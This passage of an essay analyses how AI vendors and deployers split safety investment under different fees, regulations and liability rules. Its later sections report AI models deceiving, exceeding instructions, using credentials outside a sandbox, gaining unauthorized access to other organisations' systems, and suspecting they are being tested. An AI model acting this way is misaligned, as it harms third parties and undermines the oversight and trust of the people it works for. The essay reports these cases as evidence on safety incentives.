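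The vendor's complete withdrawal depends on the equal split. Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose a new split after the regulator announces the requirement, assuming they pick the one that maximizes their combined profit. The vendor then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and invests to 0.245, almost as much as before. Safety still drops to 0.49, and the deployer earns nothing.

### Requirements on both companies

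The table applies the paper's formulas to several requirements, with an equal split throughout.

| Requirement | Vendor invests to | Final safety | Vendor earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Vendor must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
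| Vendor must reach 0.5 and deployer must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong requirement on the deployer alone makes the product safer, but the vendor invests only enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and takes all the profit. Of the five arrangements, this one earns the vendor the most, so vendors have a financial reason to argue that safety is the deployer's responsibility.

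When the regulator sets requirements for both companies, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it would without regulation. An informal promise between them wouldn't achieve this. If the vendor invested to 0.5, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25), and the vendor would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation. The EU's AI Act has roughly this form, since it sets duties for both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, though the model can't be used to judge whether the Act's standards are at the right level.

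### Ten deployers that pay for accidents

Tsoy's model has one vendor and several deployers that sell competing products. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The deployers bear all the costs of such accidents.

The vendor moves first by deciding how much data to buy for safety training. Each deployer then bargains with the vendor over the fee for using the model. After that, the deployers buy more safety data for their own versions and decide how much to sell. A deployer's cost per unit sold, apart from the vendor's fee, is:

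*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the vendor's safety data and *k* is the deployer's own. The deployer pays *a* regardless of how much data anyone buys, and *b* measures the accident costs that data can reduce. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the vendor's data fits a particular deployer's work less well than the deployer's own data. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows.

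Each deployer wants enough safety data that one more unit would cost as much as the accidents it would prevent. It buys whatever part of that total the vendor hasn't supplied. A vendor that supplies more data saves every deployer money, so the model is worth more to them and the vendor can negotiate a higher fee. This gives the vendor a reason to invest even though it pays for no accidents.

However, the vendor gets only part of the saving. Suppose there are ten deployers, each with a target of 10 units. A unit costs $1 million whoever buys it, and the vendor and each deployer split the gains from their deal equally. Suppose also that ρ is one half, so 25 units of the vendor's data are worth only 5 units of a deployer's own, but the same 25 units serve all ten deployers. The vendor starts with one unit it doesn't have to buy.

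| | Vendor's data | Worth to each deployer | Each deployer buys | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 25 units | 5 units | 5 units | $74.0 million |
| Subscription fees | 6.25 units | 2.5 units | 7.5 units | $80.3 million |
| Fees per token | 2.7 units | 1.6 units | 8.4 units | $85.3 million |

In this example, the deployers make up for the vendor's underinvestment, so the products are no less safe. The underinvestment still wastes money, because ten companies each buy protection that the vendor could have supplied once.

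The deployers would gain by jointly paying the vendor to invest more. Going from 6.25 to 25 units would cost the vendor $18.75 million and save the deployers $25 million, but the vendor's fees would rise by only half the saving, or $12.5 million. If each deployer contributed another $625,000, the vendor would break even and every deployer would still gain. But each would prefer to let the other nine pay, so they don't make the deal on their own. Tsoy suggests that the government could subsidize the vendor's investment and fund part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

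### Why the type of fee matters

In Tsoy's model, a subscription covers the cost of running the AI model plus a fixed sum. A per-token fee adds to the cost of everything the deployer sells, so a deployer that agrees to a higher fee loses customers to its rivals. If the ten deployers' products are fairly close substitutes, as the figures in the table assume, a fee increase that brings the vendor $1 costs the deployer about $1.52. The deployer therefore resists such increases more strongly, and the vendor gets about a third of the gains instead of half. As a result, the vendor invests less in safety.

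This argument is separate from the earlier one about paid repairs. Many real subscriptions, such as Anthropic's Enterprise plan, also charge for usage. If the vendor profits from those charges, the subscriptions work more like Tsoy's token fees.

A stronger vendor can be better for safety in this model. If the vendor could keep all the gains under subscription fees, it would buy the full 25 units because it would receive every dollar it saved the deployers, though the deployers would be worse off.

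### How competition and the number of deployers matter

A vendor's safety training helps all its customers, so a vendor with more customers has more reason to invest in it. The vendor in the example would buy no safety data if it had two deployers instead of ten. If it had 100, and if each deployer's target stayed at 10 and accidents fell in inverse proportion to the data, the vendor would supply the equivalent of 13.6 units to each deployer and the deployers would buy none. Base-model safety may therefore depend more on vendors with many customers than on small vendors serving one industry.

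Competition between deployers raises their safety spending, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With ten fairly similar products, each deployer's target is about 2.6 times the level that would maximize the combined profits of the vendor and the deployers, and about 17 percent above the level that would be best if customers' benefits from the products were also counted.

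That last comparison leaves out uncompensated harm to customers from accidents. Counting it could raise or lower the best level of safety. Safer AI causes fewer accidents per sale, but it also lowers deployers' costs, so they sell more and may cause more accidents in total.

In de Cornière and Taylor's model, price competition holds security spending down. In Tsoy's model, companies choose how much to sell, and safety works like a cost reduction. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends a good deal on how companies compete.

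Competition between vendors has less effect on safety investment. Tsoy argues that a deployer who could switch vendors can negotiate a lower fee but will still pay just as much extra for a safer model. This assumes that switching is costly, since competition would otherwise eliminate vendors' profits. If deployers used a freely available model instead, nobody would do the vendor's share of the safety training. In the example with 100 deployers, safety would drop from 13.6 to 10.

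### Why the two models disagree

Suppose a regulator in Tsoy's model requires each of the ten deployers to reach 12 units instead of 10. Under subscription fees, the vendor's data is still worth 2.5 units to each deployer, so each buys 9.5 units instead of 7.5. The deployers pay for the whole increase, but the vendor doesn't cut back on its data.

A requirement can also make the vendor invest more. If the deployers' own target were only 2 units, the vendor would supply the equivalent of 2.15 and the deployers would buy nothing. If a regulator then required 2.4, the vendor would supply all 2.4, because deployers who had to buy the missing data themselves would agree only to a lower fee. A very strict requirement could still do harm, because deployers might stop using AI.

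The most important difference between the models is when the companies settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' example, they fix the vendor's percentage before the vendor invests. Once the deployer has to reach 0.49, the vendor receives the same 0.245 whether it has done half the work or none. In Tsoy's model, the deployers bargain knowing how much safety training the vendor has done, so they pay less if it leaves more of the work to them.

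In a slightly modified version of Laufer and colleagues' example, the vendor invests first, and then the two companies bargain over a flat fee that divides the remaining gains equally. This version is an original calculation, not a result from either paper. Without regulation, the vendor still invests to 0.25, but the deployer raises safety to 0.75 because it now keeps all the extra revenue from its own improvements. That already exceeds a requirement of 0.49, so such a requirement changes nothing. If the regulator requires the deployer to reach 1, the vendor invests more, to 0.33, because its work now spares the deployer some very expensive improvements.

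The backfiring disappears even though there is still only one deployer and costs still rise with the square of the improvement. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of bargaining and competition, but this calculation suggests that the bargaining matters most. Laufer and colleagues also expect their proof to work for costs that rise even more steeply. Tsoy's investment results are similar with other cost curves, as long as each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the last.

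Vendors usually set prices after training a model, as Tsoy assumes. But a deployer with a long fixed-price contract has agreed on a price before the vendor decides how much to invest in the next model. That timing is closer to Laufer and colleagues' example.

Tsoy also assumes that deployers can see how safe the model is before they agree on the fee. If they can't, as in Case B, the vendor doesn't earn a higher fee by making the model safer. The vendor in the ten-deployer example would have no reason to buy safety data. If the deployers discovered this in time to reach their targets, they would each buy 9 units, for a total of $90 million. If they discovered it too late, their products would be less safe as well.

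### Making the vendor liable

In an appendix, Tsoy considers a case where the vendor pays for some of the accidents. As in Case A, a rule that only reallocates existing costs changes the fees but not anyone's investment or profit.

Tsoy gets this result by assuming that the vendor and each deployer bargain over the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee. A liable vendor would want its customers to take care. Microsoft, for example, makes its copyright protection conditional on customers using certain filters.

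A rule that creates new liability can raise or lower investment. Suppose running costs and unavoidable accidents equal half the highest price any customer would pay, and assume again that the accidents training can prevent fall in inverse proportion to the data. If the new liability is for these preventable accidents and raises their cost by half, each deployer's target rises by 22 percent.

But suppose most of the new liability is for accidents that training would not prevent. If unavoidable costs rise to 70 percent of the highest price and preventable accident costs rise by only 10 percent, the target falls by 19 percent, because the companies sell less and each improvement in safety saves money on fewer sales. Germany's defense for defects that nobody could have discovered limits this liability.

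### If the vendor also sells the safeguard

Neither paper covers a vendor that also sells deployers a safeguard. The calculations here are inferences, made by adding revenue from safeguard sales to the two papers' models in the simplest way.

Suppose the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' example improves safety by using the vendor's safeguard, and pays the vendor 0.1 for each unit of safety it adds, on top of its other costs. Without regulation, the vendor still raises safety to 0.25, because its work doesn't change how much the deployer adds. The safeguard's price makes the deployer add a little less, so final safety is 0.45.

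Now the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.31. A requirement this weak would have no effect if the vendor earned nothing from safeguards. But because the vendor does earn safeguard revenue, it makes slightly more by investing nothing and selling the deployer all 0.31 units, so safety falls from 0.45 to 0.31. Safeguard revenue therefore makes a weak requirement more likely to reduce safety. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 of the vendor and 1 of the deployer, the vendor can't cut its investment. Safety reaches 1 as before, and the safeguard only transfers 0.05 from the deployer to the vendor.

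In Tsoy's model with subscription fees, suppose the ten deployers buy their additional safety from the vendor's safeguard, still at $1 million a unit, of which $200,000 is the vendor's profit. When better training saves a deployer $1 million, the vendor gains $500,000 in fees but loses $200,000 in safeguard profit, so it invests less in training. Each deployer then gets 1.5 units of safety from training instead of 2.5, and buys 8.5 units of safeguard instead of 7.5. If the profit were $300,000 a unit, the vendor would buy no safety data.

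As in Case B, safeguard revenue gives the vendor less reason to prevent errors. The effect is smaller if the vendor and deployer bargain over the agent and the safeguard together. The vendor then has to give back part of its safeguard profit through a lower agent fee, and its training is worth 2 units to each deployer.

The deployers still reach their target of 10 units in all these cases, but the target depends on the safeguard's price. If an independent company sold an equally good safeguard for $800,000 a unit, the target would rise to about 11.2. An expensive safeguard can therefore leave the final product less safe even when deployers know exactly what they are buying.

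### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI shelved a model for safety reasons in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and was expected to offer it in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

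OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it doesn't leave base-model safety entirely to its customers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement at working without human help. An agent that works alone is worth more to deployers, but it can also do more damage if it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may have expected deployers to pay less for an agent they couldn't trust, as in Tsoy's model. It may also have worried about its reputation, which Tsoy leaves out, or about harm to people who weren't its customers.

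Withholding the model probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The decision shows that OpenAI has a minimum safety standard, but not how much it spends on training models to exceed it.

### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are closer to a direct measure of base-model safety. The company tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3 percent.

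PocketOS lost its database because a model used credentials it wasn't given. A model less inclined to do this protects every deployer, including those that buy no add-ons. The improvement is evidence that vendors that sell safeguards still do some work on the safety of their models.

But a deployer couldn't use 3.1 percent as the error rate in the worked model. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model, so most ordinary tasks should be less risky. On the other hand, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

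Anthropic also had a strong reason to work on this problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. They were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models, so their training was one of the few remaining protections.

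Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After discovering a fourth that the search had missed, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious. The effort was large but aimed at finding past failures. Such incidents also attract regulators and bad publicity in a way that a subtle bug in one deployer's code doesn't. A vendor could work hard on dramatic failures and still do too little about ordinary errors, which are the kind Tsoy's model covers.

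### Why large improvements don't prove that vendors invest enough

Whether a vendor invests enough depends on how the cost of the next improvement compares with the losses it would prevent for everyone. A large past improvement doesn't show whether the next one is worth making. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vendor spent $50 million to cut a harmful behavior from 39 percent of scenarios to 3.1 percent, which prevented $500 million in losses. Halving the remaining rate would cost another $20 million and prevent another $22 million in losses.

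Both improvements are worth making. But if the vendor receives only half the benefit through its fees, it gains $250 million from the large improvement and $11 million from the small one, so it will pay for only the large one. A vendor can therefore underinvest and still report a 92 percent reduction.

It would help to know how a vendor divides its safety budget between training, free protections and paid safeguards, but the figures would be hard to interpret. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model is better at discovering vulnerabilities. That skill could help a coding agent avoid security flaws and also help a paid reviewer find them, so an accountant would have no obvious way to divide the training cost between the agent and the reviewer.

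Error rates would be more informative if the independent checks suggested earlier covered each new version of an agent with all paid safeguards switched off. If the safeguards kept improving while the agent's own error rate stayed the same, that would support the suspicion that the vendor was putting its effort into the product it could charge extra for. It wouldn't be proof, because some errors may be easier to catch than to prevent.
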